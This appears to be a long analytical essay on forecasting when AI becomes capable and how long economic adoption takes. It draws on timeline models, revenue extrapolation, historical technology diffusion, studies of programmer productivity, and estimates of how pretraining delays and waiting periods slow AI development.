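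The main reason for the change was a report by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, using the most aggressive version of their model, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

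Lifland and colleagues describe TED-AI as AI that can automate all white-collar work. They give even odds that it will exist by the end of 2027, not that white-collar work will have disappeared by then. An AI running in a data centre that could do all this work, including reviewing contracts better than the best lawyer, would count even if no law firm had access to it.

A simpler model gives later dates but has the same gap. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026, uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its main output is f, the share of AI research tasks that AI automates, which rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows. Human researchers concentrate on the remaining tasks, so the speed-up from automation is 1/(1 − f), the same formula used for the minimum gain in output when AI takes over part of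 an economy. In the median simulation, f reaches 99% in 2032, which corresponds to a hundredfold speed-up in labour.

The note describes f both as the share of tasks that AI could automate and as the share it has automated. Within an AI company, the two may be close enough that the difference doesn't matter. METR says that the model, unlike GATE, leaves out effects on the broader economy that feed back into AI progress. The note still describes the result for 2035 as clearly transformative AI, because research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher. Under the definition used for economic forecasts, AI would be transformative only once something outside the research lab had changed.

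### Extrapolating revenue

One of the AI Futures Project's methods does depend on customers. In December 2025 the forecasters noted that frontier AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, and asked when it would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the whole world economy in recent years. Revenue has to grow 5,000-fold, so the time it takes is

years = ln(5,000) / ln(annual growth factor)

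With growth of 4.1 times a year, this takes 6.0 years, until around the end of 2031. The result is very sensitive to the growth factor. At three times a year it takes 7.8 years, until the second half of 2033, and at twice a year it takes 12.3 years, until 2038.

Unlike the others, this is an impact date, because AI companies can earn $100 trillion only if people use their services. The growth factor therefore includes both parts of the lag, but doesn't separate them. A law firm's spending on AI can rise because the AI has become good enough for a new task, because lawyers use it on more of their contracts, or because the price has gone up. The factor of 4.1 combines all three, and someone who extends it for six years assumes that together they will keep increasing spending at the same rate.

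Adoption can't keep growing indefinitely, because AI can't be used in more than 100% of the instances of a task. Suppose revenue grows 4.1-fold a year because AI use doubles among the tasks it can already do, while all other factors together contribute 2.05-fold growth. If AI is initially used in 10% of instances of those tasks, it reaches 100% after 3.3 years. Revenue is then about $2.2 trillion and can grow only 2.05-fold a year. It reaches $100 trillion after 8.7 years, in 2034, nearly three years later than in the simple extrapolation. The split is invented, but any split that attributes part of recent growth to adoption has the same effect unless something else speeds up to replace it.

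The AI Futures Project gives the method some weight but acknowledges its weaknesses. Every earlier technology sector that grew this fast eventually levelled off, though the forecasters think AI could be an exception because in principle it can do everything. Revenue trends also change often, and nobody knows what level of revenue would indicate AGI.

The August 2026 version ties revenue to ability instead of to the calendar. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The leading AI developer's revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, so

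revenue = current revenue × 10^(points gained / 15)

The forecasters guess how much revenue the leading company will have when it first has an Automated Coder. They use the formula to find the score that matches that revenue, then use their model to predict when AI will reach that score. The forecast can therefore change if, for example, companies build data centres more slowly and AI improves less.

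The leading models now score about 161 and gain about 15 points a year, so the formula implies tenfold revenue growth each year. Anthropic's revenue has grown that fast for several years, but Lifland and colleagues expect this growth to slow soon and use a median of five- to sevenfold a year. If AI keeps improving by 15 points a year, revenue then grows tenfold for every 18 to 21 points instead of every 15. They based this adjustment on judgement, and it is the closest the model comes to a setting for how readily the world buys AI.

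They caution that revenue also depends on factors other than ability, such as a company's profit margin and the share of its computing power it uses to serve customers, and that the relationship may not be exponential. They don't mention how quickly customers adopt AI, which also affects revenue. If firms became more reluctant to buy, revenue would rise less for each point on the index, and the method would give a later date for the Automated Coder even though the AI was no less capable. The same would happen if a company kept its best models for its own research, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027. In the project's own scenario, revenue would therefore be a poor guide to ability at the time when it mattered most.

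The uplift, revenue and test-based methods give similar AC dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident in them. But each method relies on a guessed threshold, and the forecasters say their existing views may have unconsciously influenced the values they chose. They give the uplift method the most weight. The November update lists no method that uses revenue. One of its methods extrapolates how much of its own research Anthropic has automated, which measures use, but again inside an AI company.

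### Scenarios with slow integration

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, finished a very different set of five scenarios the same month AI 2027 came out, and published them as *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*. Each scenario has two endings, and CFG's *The future of AI* sets out the assumptions behind each one. In the slowest scenario, "Plateau", integrating AI into complex business processes "takes years, not months", because firms must customise the systems, review their security and train staff. Simple uses such as translation and writing spread sooner.

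CFG doesn't specify how many years it means by "years", but the story's dates suggest three to four from early professional use to general use. Accountants rely on specialised AI agents every day by late 2025, and coding agents are routine in software teams by mid-2026. In the calmer of the two endings, AI is a normal part of daily life by 2029.

A second scenario, "Big AI", has more capable agents and describes output in more detail. Agents enter real workflows in late 2025. In early 2027 official statistics still show no major productivity gain, and by the end of that year agents can handle projects lasting several hours, with frequent guidance. Some multinationals reorganise around them, while inertia and internal incentives hold others back. In one ending, many developed economies report modest increases in growth in late 2028. In the other, American growth is about one percentage point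 higher that year. GDP therefore shows a visible effect about three years after agents enter real workflows, whereas in AI 2027 a boom comes five months after the release of Agent-3-mini. Three years is not especially slow by historical standards. The earlier technologies in McKinsey's comparison took eight to 28 years to spread almost completely, though a first visible effect comes sooner than that.

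CFG's scenarios differ from AI 2027 in how capable AI becomes, as well as in how quickly it is adopted. In "Plateau", good training data also runs short and AI stops improving much, so there is less to adopt. In "Big AI", agents still need human oversight and can't do original research. Neither scenario shows what happens if AI becomes as capable as Agent-3-mini and firms still take three years to use it.

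The way CFG built its scenarios makes this combination hard to produce. CFG started with 25 factors and kept nine as core parameters, each either true or false, which gives 512 possible combinations. One core parameter concerns capability, namely whether AI agents can reliably do common tasks from low-to-average-paid jobs. CFG also considered two measures of economic change, weekly use by more than a billion people and a rise of at least five percentage points in American unemployment, but dropped both from the core list as "downstream". It reasoned that use depends largely on what AI can do, competition between developers and whether safeguards work, and that job losses depend largely on how autonomous AI is.

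That is a sensible way to limit the number of scenarios, but it treats adoption as a consequence of the other factors. Two worlds with identical AI but different rates of adoption would have the same nine values and count as one scenario. AI 2027 has a similar limitation because it tells a single story up to October 2027, which pairs each level of AI with only one speed of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow diffusion even if AI methods keep improving, but neither set of scenarios includes a timetable for that outcome.

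### How AI 2027 has fared

AI 2027 gives dates and figures that can be checked against events. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August Lifland and colleagues had raised this to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. They estimated that at 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

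AI 2027's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was nearly right. So was its estimate that China's best models would be about six months behind, since the measured gap was about seven. But China had not merged its AI companies into a national project, as it does in the scenario in mid-2026, and OpenBrain's real counterparts had weaker security than the scenario gave it. The largest error was about how important the public thinks AI is. The survey that the forecasters had chosen to measure this showed no change, and they now wonder whether they picked the wrong one.

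In August, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research was well behind the other technical measures, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its size at the start of the scenario. Three months later, after METR's report, they put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. The two measures are not identical, but such a large change suggests that the August grade depended heavily on a quantity nobody could measure well.

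Revenue is the main economic prediction that can be checked so far, and it seems to have done better than the research speed-up prediction did in August. AI 2027 gives OpenBrain revenue of $35 billion in 2026. If the $20 billion that the AI Futures Project reported for late 2025 belonged to the leading company and grew 4.1-fold over the following year, revenue for 2026 would come to about $44 billion, so the prediction was, if anything, low. Sales of individual products have also grown very quickly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion in February 2026, nine months after its release.

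AI 2027 succeeded in forecasting in April 2025 that people would be willing to pay for AI, as good revenue figures show, but these figures are much weaker evidence for the intervals in its timetable. The scenario puts the trouble for junior programmers in late 2026, after the August grading, and the collapse in hiring, the GDP boom and the robot factories in 2027 and 2028. The 70% to 90% grade therefore covers hardly any of its claims about how fast the economy changes once the AI exists. Applying the grade to those claims assumes that factory building slows down in the same proportion as AI research, and the forecasters have no measurements of factory building. On that assumption, at 75% of the scenario's pace from April 2025, production would reach a million robots a month in spring 2030 instead of at the end of 2028.

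## How long are adoption lags in practice, and is AI's shorter?

Forecasters can estimate the lag from earlier technologies or from AI's first few years of use. Published figures range from less than a year to about half a century, both because technologies differ a great deal and because researchers measure the lag between different events. A modeller therefore has to check what each figure measures before using it.

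### What the historical estimates measure

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 47 years after its invention, and the median was 35 years. In the 2010 version, the average is 45 years.

Their "adoption lag" is the time between a technology's invention anywhere in the world and its arrival in a particular country. This is closer to a deployment lag for each country, and does not measure how long the technology takes to spread through an economy.

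Records of first use are rare, so Comin and Hobijn infer when a technology arrived in a country from how its use later grew. In their equation, the logarithm of a technology's use depends on national income, a steady trend and ln(t − T), where t is the current year and T is the year of arrival. The last term rises steeply just after T and then flattens, so a country whose curve is still steep must have started recently. For steam and motor ships, the method gives arrival dates of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Counting from the first American steamboat patent in 1788, the American lag was 25 years. In almost a third of cases, the method implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention, and Comin and Hobijn left those cases out.

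They also found that lags have shortened, by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later a technology was invented. This trend began long before computers. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extend this work to 31 technologies, including recent ones, and find an average lag of 41 years. Electricity took 49 years, cars 39, personal computers 14, the internet six and 4G mobile networks two. The abstract gives a lag of 15 years for technologies from after 2000, but the paper's results include only two such technologies, 3G and 4G, with lags of seven and two years.

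Adoption lags can be long even for recent technologies. Electric cars had a lag of 37 years, counting from a 1973 General Motors prototype, though it would be much shorter if counted from the first mass-market electric car. The lag for language models also depends on the starting point, since the transformer, the design that underlies them, dates from 2017, five years before the release of ChatGPT.

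In Fink and colleagues' regression, the lag shrinks by about 1.1% with each later year of invention. Extending that trend to 2022 gives a lag of about eight years. ChatGPT was available in much of the world within months, so AI is well ahead of the trend on this measure. This is weak evidence about economic effects, because a technology can arrive in a country without doing much of the work there. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies, but falling further behind in how widely they use them.

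Electric motors in American factories show how long a technology can take to spread after its first use. Factories began using them about two years after the invention of electricity, which Fink and colleagues date to 1882. But electricity supplied only a little over half of the power in manufacturing by 1919, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003). It reached nearly 80% in 1929, which Devine (1983) puts at 45 years after the first use in a factory. This period is close in length to the 49-year average for electricity across countries, but that average covers an earlier stage, the lag before a country begins to use electricity.

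David and Wright attribute the slow spread of electric power in manufacturing mainly to old factories that still worked. Owners had built them around steam or water power, and replacing them early didn't pay. Many owners added electric motors to the existing machinery, with each motor turning a shaft that drove a group of machines. When firms built new plants in the 1920s, they could give every machine its own motor. This removed the need for heavy overhead shafts, so factories could have a single storey, with machines arranged in the order of the work. Manufacturing productivity grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year.

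David and Wright credit changes in prices as well as electricity itself. Power from regional utilities became much cheaper after about 1914, and the end of mass immigration from Europe helped to make industrial labour 50% to 70% more expensive, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had new reasons to reorganise just as cheaper power made it more practical. The 45-year lag partly reflects these American conditions, so modellers can't assume it applies to every powerful technology. The comparison also fits warehouses and factories better than law firms, which can use AI for contract review without replacing their buildings.

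The productivity J-curve is a measurement effect in which measured productivity dips while firms reorganise around a new technology. Suppose two of a law firm's 20 lawyers spend a year rewriting its procedures around AI. The firm bills a tenth less, and its measured productivity falls because the new procedures don't count as output. When the procedures later make the firm more productive, measured productivity rises by more than it should, because the investment behind the gain never appeared in the accounts. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) calculate in *The Productivity J-Curve* that counting such investment associated with computer hardware and software would put American productivity 15.9% above its official level at the end of 2017.

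That figure measures the size of an error, not a length of time, so modelers can't use it as a lag. It matters for impact dates based on GDP, which may come well after firms have begun to use AI seriously.

### How far AI has spread

AI has gained users very quickly. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about one person in seven worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a study which found that 40% of American adults had adopted generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years. They object that the comparison ignores hours of use, and that computers were expensive while a chatbot can be free.

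Firms have been slower to adopt AI. In the US Census Bureau's survey, only 18% of firms used it in late 2025, three years after ChatGPT came out, and that figure includes firms that used it for very little.

The share of work done with AI is lower still, and the estimates are too rough to show how fast it is growing. Korinek and colleagues' starting values for mid-2026 give a share of 1.4%, counting tasks weighted by how fully AI does them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a different measure, the share of work hours, which was estimated at 0.5% to 3.5% in August 2024. The 2026 figure falls within that range, although AI use clearly grew a great deal in between.

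Revenue is easier to measure. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. That is about 0.2% of the roughly $50 trillion the world's workers earn each year. But this comparison understates AI's share of the work if AI costs much less than a person doing the same task. If a firm pays $5 for an AI contract review that used to take $500 of a lawyer's time, AI has taken over the whole task, but the revenue is only 1% of the wages it replaced.

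One estimate suggests that AI is spreading across American states about ten times faster than important twentieth-century technologies did. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude use per person across states in August and November 2025. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when every state has the same use per person, fell from 0.37 to 0.32. If that trend continued, use per person would be equal across states within two to five years. The earlier technologies took about half a century to spread fully across the country.

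Appel and colleagues warn that the estimate is based on three months of change and that they can't rule out a much slower pace. Use could also become equal across states while remaining light, for example if lawyers in every state used Claude for only one contract in 20. Between countries, the inequality in use hardly changed over those three months.

In the same data, AI use is uneven across kinds of work. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of conversations on Claude's website and app. Computing and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, accounted for a third of those conversations and nearly half of the traffic from businesses that connect Claude to their own software. An average lag for the whole economy therefore combines software development, where AI already does a lot, with many occupations where it does almost nothing.

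### Two studies of programmers

Coding is the best place to look for a short lag. Programmers like new tools and don't need a regulator's approval to use them, and AI is good at the work. By the end of 2024, about a third of newly written software functions in the United States involved AI, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. The study it describes covered 30 million contributions by about 160,000 programmers.

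*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one mid-sized software company from before most of its engineers used AI until AI wrote most of their code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told the engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the team has accepted) per engineer per month. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools.

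The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. He et al. compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. They didn't compare users with non-users directly because keen developers adopted AI first and had already been more productive before they did.

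Output barely changed when the order went out. It rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, then kept rising as the developer used it more. The company came close to its target only in April 2026, the tenth month. Part of the doubling may have had other causes, since AI accounts for a 50% increase in the estimate that controls most strictly for changes common to everyone. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the rise, and the extra pull requests were larger than before, so developers weren't just cutting the same work into smaller pieces.

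The gain was concentrated in code repositories created since 2022 and almost absent from older ones. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Within months of the order, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes the company later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, but some faults take longer than a few months to appear.

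First use, intensive use and reorganised work took very different amounts of time within a single company. A developer could start using AI in a day and gain 12%, but learning to use it heavily took most of a year. The company reorganised its code reviewing only because the old process was overloaded, and it had not extended the gains to its oldest code by the end of the data. He and colleagues consider the company an unusually favourable case and treat its results as an upper limit for other companies.

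In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced AI's effect beyond the writing of code. They matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with similar developers and compared their activity around the time they adopted AI tools. They measured coding activity in commits, which are saved sets of changes. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised commits by 40%. The cumulative gain rose to 140% with the addition of agents that work in conversation with the programmer, and to 180% with agents that work on their own.

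The gain in output shrinks at each step towards a finished product. MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, reports that the 180% increase in coding activity led to 50% more projects and 30% more software releases. Quartz (2026) reports 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases, and it is unclear why the two release figures differ. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

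They attribute the pattern to the work that humans still do, such as deciding what to build and checking it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, half the value that Korinek and colleagues use between tasks. The lower the elasticity, the more the remaining human work limits output. Suppose coding is half the work of a release and the human half stays the same. Under the standard formula with an elasticity of 0.25, even unlimited code would raise the number of releases by only 26%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the limit would be 100%.

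Pull requests overstate the gain if nobody needs the extra changes. Releases may understate it, because one release can contain more features than before. Total app use is a particularly strict test, since people have limited time for apps and may switch to better ones instead of using apps more. Still, a doubling of pull requests clearly does not mean that the software industry's output has doubled. The gap between code and releases closes when AI takes over the remaining steps or firms find a way to do without them, not after a set number of years.

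### Slow institutions or missing ability?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because people, organisations and laws adapt at their own speed however fast AI methods improve. They think adoption is most constrained where mistakes are dangerous. In earlier work on software that predicts what individuals will do, for example in criminal justice and insurance, they found that most of it used simple statistical methods that are decades old.

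That finding has another possible explanation. Complicated models often predict such outcomes hardly any better than simple ones, so an agency that keeps its old software may be giving up little accuracy. The apparent delay would then be a sensible response to a technology that doesn't yet work well enough.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel generalised this suspicion in *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025), where he called the appeal to slow diffusion "cope", an excuse for abilities that AI models lack. Firms hire people all the time, he argued, and an AI as capable as a person would be easier to hire. It could read all of a company's documents within minutes, and every copy would know what one had learned. Employers take a risk with each new recruit, but they could copy an AI that had already proved itself. Patel added that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and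 that AI companies earned far less because their models couldn't do most of the work.

The argument is strongest for AI that could replace a whole employee, because the firm can keep its existing workflow. AI that does only part of a job requires the firm to rearrange the rest, which is the slow process that David and Wright describe. Patel's comparison with recruitment also leaves out what a recruit brings besides ability. A lawyer, for example, has a licence, can sign an opinion and can be sued for a bad one. An AI with better legal judgement would still lack this legal status, which only courts and legislatures can grant. Low prices could also keep AI revenue small even after AI had taken over a good deal of work.

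Much of the disagreement is about what to call the same obstacle. If an AI reviews contracts badly because nobody has told it which clauses a client refuses, Narayanan and Kapoor would see unwritten knowledge that a firm needs time to pass on. Patel would see an AI that can't learn on the job as a new lawyer does. The label affects forecasts because a better model might remove the obstacle overnight if it is a missing ability, but not if the firm has to change.

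The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, helps to separate the two. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent in the original paper scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

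In October 2025, clients still hired people for nearly all such projects because AI could match the professional in only one out of 40. The lag between capability and adoption had not begun for the other 39, so an economist who attributed the hiring to habit or distrust would have been mistaken.

The index also shows how growing use can hide a growing lag. Suppose clients gave AI 2% of these projects in October 2025 and 10% in November 2026. Use would have risen fivefold but fallen from 80% to 24% as a share of the projects AI could do.

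Even if an AI scores 41.3%, clients may not be able to safely hand over that share of projects, because they can't always tell in advance which ones it will get right, and checking a poor result takes time. A client who has to inspect ten projects to find four good ones may prefer to pay a person. So some of the remaining reluctance to use AI would still be due to its unreliability.

The study by He and colleagues offers some evidence that adoption takes time even when the AI is good enough. Developers who had used AI more gained more than their colleagues did in the same month, when the same models were available. Better models alone can't explain that difference, so part of the ten months was probably time spent learning. But nobody assigned developers to use AI heavily or lightly, so those who gained most from it may have chosen to use it more. The weak gains in old code are equally hard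 to interpret, because AI may have been worse at that code or the company may not have prepared the code for AI.

Patel has since changed his mind about how soon AI will be able to do the work. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. This revision concerns when AI becomes capable, not how much institutions matter. Combined with his earlier argument, it would put the economic effects soon after 2030, while someone who accepts his new dates and Narayanan and Kapoor's view of institutions would expect them decades later. Progress in mathematics can't show which view of institutions is right,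 because mathematicians can use a proof as soon as they have checked it, without any firm having to reorganise first.

### Which values a modeller could defend

The evidence doesn't support a single lag for the whole economy. The table gives rough ranges for the time between AI becoming able to do a kind of work and being used for it in most places where that would be profitable. These ranges are inferred from the studies above, and nobody has measured them directly.

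| Kind of work | Defensible lag | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code in firms that want to use AI | 1 to 3 years | Ten months to double pull requests at one company |
| Office work that a firm can reorganise by itself | 5 to 15 years | Share of work done with AI since 2022; lags for computers and the internet |
| Work that needs new buildings or machinery | 10 to 45 years | Electric motors in American factories |
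| Licensed or dangerous work | Unknown, possibly decades | Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about institutions |

The range for coding has the best support. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90% during the study, with most of the rise after the June 2025 order. The upper end of the range allows for less eager firms and older code. The range covers only writing code, because the evidence on releases does not show when the rest of the work will catch up.

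For office work, the range depends heavily on how much AI was used when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, which nobody recorded. Korinek and colleagues put AI use at 10% of instances in mid-2026. If it was 1% at ChatGPT's release and has followed a logistic curve since, it will reach 90% in late 2032, ten years after the release. If it was 0.1%, it has grown much faster and will reach 90% in late 2029, after seven years. The 10% also leaves out tasks that AI could do but is rarely given, so the lags may be longer.

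The logistic curve may also be the wrong shape. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies don't follow it when the measure of adoption includes how intensively people use them as well as how many people use them. Models of AI's economic effects need a measure that includes intensity.

The range for work with new equipment is wide because factory electrification had a slow phase and a fast one. Electricity took about 35 years to reach half of factory power, but only ten more to reach nearly 80%, once firms had their own reasons to build new plants. A modeller who expects cheap capital and scarce labour could defend an estimate near the lower end.

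No completed case of AI adoption exists in licensed or dangerous work, so the lag there can't be estimated from one. A modeller could reasonably try lags from a few years to several decades and report how much the result changes.

All four ranges assume that people carry out adoption. If AI became able to redesign a firm's procedures and train its staff, as it does in AI 2027, adoption might take far less time than the historical figures, but no study has yet observed this. AI's abilities have also changed too fast for anyone to time the full adoption of one fixed system. The company in He and colleagues' study went through three major model releases in the nine months after June 2025, and its records don't include which model a developer was using.

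## Does slow adoption also delay the development of stronger AI?

Companies develop AI partly with AI and partly with the money it earns, so slow adoption of today's systems may delay the next ones. Modellers who add a lag only between the capability date and the impact date assume that adoption does not affect the capability date.

Using AI can speed up the development of stronger AI in three ways. First, engineers at an AI company can have AI write code, run experiments or help design chips, so the next model arrives sooner. Second, a developer can spend its revenue, such as what a law firm pays for contract reviews, on more computing power. Third, if AI raises output in many industries, the world has more to spend on chips and data centres even if it spends the same share of its income on them.

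Each channel depends on different users. AI labour in research requires adoption only at AI companies and chip makers. Revenue requires paying customers, and growth requires enough use across the economy to raise total output. A ten-year lag at law firms and hospitals could therefore reduce revenue and slow growth without affecting research labour.

| Model | AI labour in AI research | Revenue that pays for computing | A larger economy that can spend more |
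|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Yes, in software and hardware research | Not in detail | Yes |
| GATE | Only by raising the output that pays for research | No | Yes |
| AI Futures Model | Yes, in software research only | No, revenue only helps to date the Automated Coder | No |
| Korinek and colleagues | No | No | Only for general research, which does not improve AI |

None of these models includes all three channels, and none can show what would happen if customers bought too little AI to pay for the next round of chips.

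### Between five years and 12

Davidson estimated the feedback's effect on takeoff by running the Full Takeoff Model with his best-guess inputs, with and without AI's help. If human investment alone drives progress, going from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them takes about 12 years. He compares this case to a world in which companies use AI only for demonstrations. If AI starts work on each task as soon as it could readily do it, takeoff takes about five years. With a lag in every channel, takeoff should take between five and 12 years.

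A rough calculation shows where in that range the length of takeoff might fall for a given lag. Suppose takeoff would last 12 years at a steady pace without AI's help, and the share of research AI can do rises from 0 to 100% in proportion to progress. If AI does a share f of the research, progress is 1/(1 − f) times as fast. With immediate use, takeoff lasts six years, close to Davidson's five. If researchers can only use the abilities AI had a year earlier, it lasts about 7.6 years. A two-year lag gives about 8.5 years, and a five-year lag gives a little over ten.

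In this example, a one-year lag in adoption delays stronger AI by more than a year, because slower research delays the next set of abilities, which researchers then also start using late. Longer lags cause less delay per year of lag, because AI's help can save only six years in total.

Takeoff could last longer than 12 years, though, if investors waited for revenue and customers were slow to buy. Both of Davidson's runs instead include the surge of investment at wake-up, which doesn't depend on anyone using AI. World spending on AI chips then doubles about every three years.

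The feedback also affects the date of AGI, because AI starts to help with research before it can do 20% of the economy's tasks. Davidson estimates that help from earlier systems brings AGI forward by about six years.

### Which lags matter most

Davidson expects short lags in AI research and chip production, which face less regulation and have no outside customers to persuade. Research may also be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. In one of his examples, AI has automated 40% of research tasks by the time it could readily automate 20% of tasks in general. AI could therefore strongly accelerate its own development while adoption in sectors such as law was still at an early stage.

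He is less sure about hardware. He writes that deployment lags might be long enough for AGI to arrive before earlier AI has had much effect on chips.

The growth channel is weak at first. If AI raises world growth from 3% to 7% a year in the Full Takeoff Model, spending on the largest training run grows four percentage points faster. In Davidson's simpler calculation without automation, effective compute grows by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, a continuously compounded rate of roughly 90%. Losing the four points would slow that growth by less than a twentieth. The channel becomes stronger later in the simulation as output accelerates, but a deployment lag would make this happen more slowly.

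Slow adoption by ordinary firms would therefore affect AI progress mainly through revenue.

### Delays inside AI companies

Even if an AI company uses its new models immediately, it has to train them first. A better algorithm doesn't make AI more capable until someone trains a model with it, and the original AI Futures Model left out this step. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began simulating the leading company's training runs, which made the modeled takeoffs somewhat slower and very fast ones less likely. Halstead sets a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and TED-AI in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for other steps the model may omit.

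Training time has an effect on the feedback similar to that of deployment lag, because it delays when a research idea can help with further research. It isn't part of the deployment lag, though, since the new AI can't do anything until training is over.

Forecasters can also use the revised model to estimate the effect of deliberate delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This gives Anthropic time to improve security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the project's modelling, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

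A six-week delay can shrink to a few days because Anthropic's researchers still have their existing models and can spend the time improving algorithms. When training starts in January, it can use everything they have learned since November. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post by annawang (2026), calls this build-up an algorithmic overhang.

The company loses the extra help that the new model would have given during those six weeks. If research with the old model is, say, 6% slower than it would be with the new one, the company loses about two and a half days of progress over the 42 days. The 6% is only an illustration, since Lifland's estimate comes from a simulation. Customers lose more time than researchers do. If training takes as long as planned, they get the new model six weeks late, though it may be slightly better than the one they would have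 had.

A delay that recurs with every model slows development far more. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if kept up throughout takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland assumes that the longer waits apply to every small improvement from January 2027.

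*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's takeoff model to look further ahead, to superintelligence. It finds that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delays it by 126. Gould and Bostock consider 126 days a small delay, and attribute it to researchers being able to keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. But the delay is still about twice as long as the wait, because each late model helps make the next one late, as in the rough calculation above.

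A modeller who adds a lag to AI research therefore has to decide whether the lag occurs once or with every new model. In Lifland's estimates, a 14-day wait postpones TED-AI by about ten times as much as Anthropic's training delay postpones dangerous capabilities, even though the wait is only a third as long as the training delay.

### Evidence from Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI speeds up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team studied performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

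The doubling they found in Anthropic's pace applies to well-defined tasks and is relative to March 2024 to October 2025. They are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Their estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration is tentative, and other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. They found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

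The factor of two is uncertain. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include models from other companies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), gives a range of about 1.3 to 3. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have accelerated less. The evidence that METR found most informative often had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of it, so outsiders can't check how METR arrived at 80%.

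Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so if AI makes them more productive, the company has good reason to buy more of it for experiments. This is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out as an explanation. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

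If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Multiplying METR's 80% by that share gives about 44% for AI's labour, which is consistent with Tadepalli's figure.

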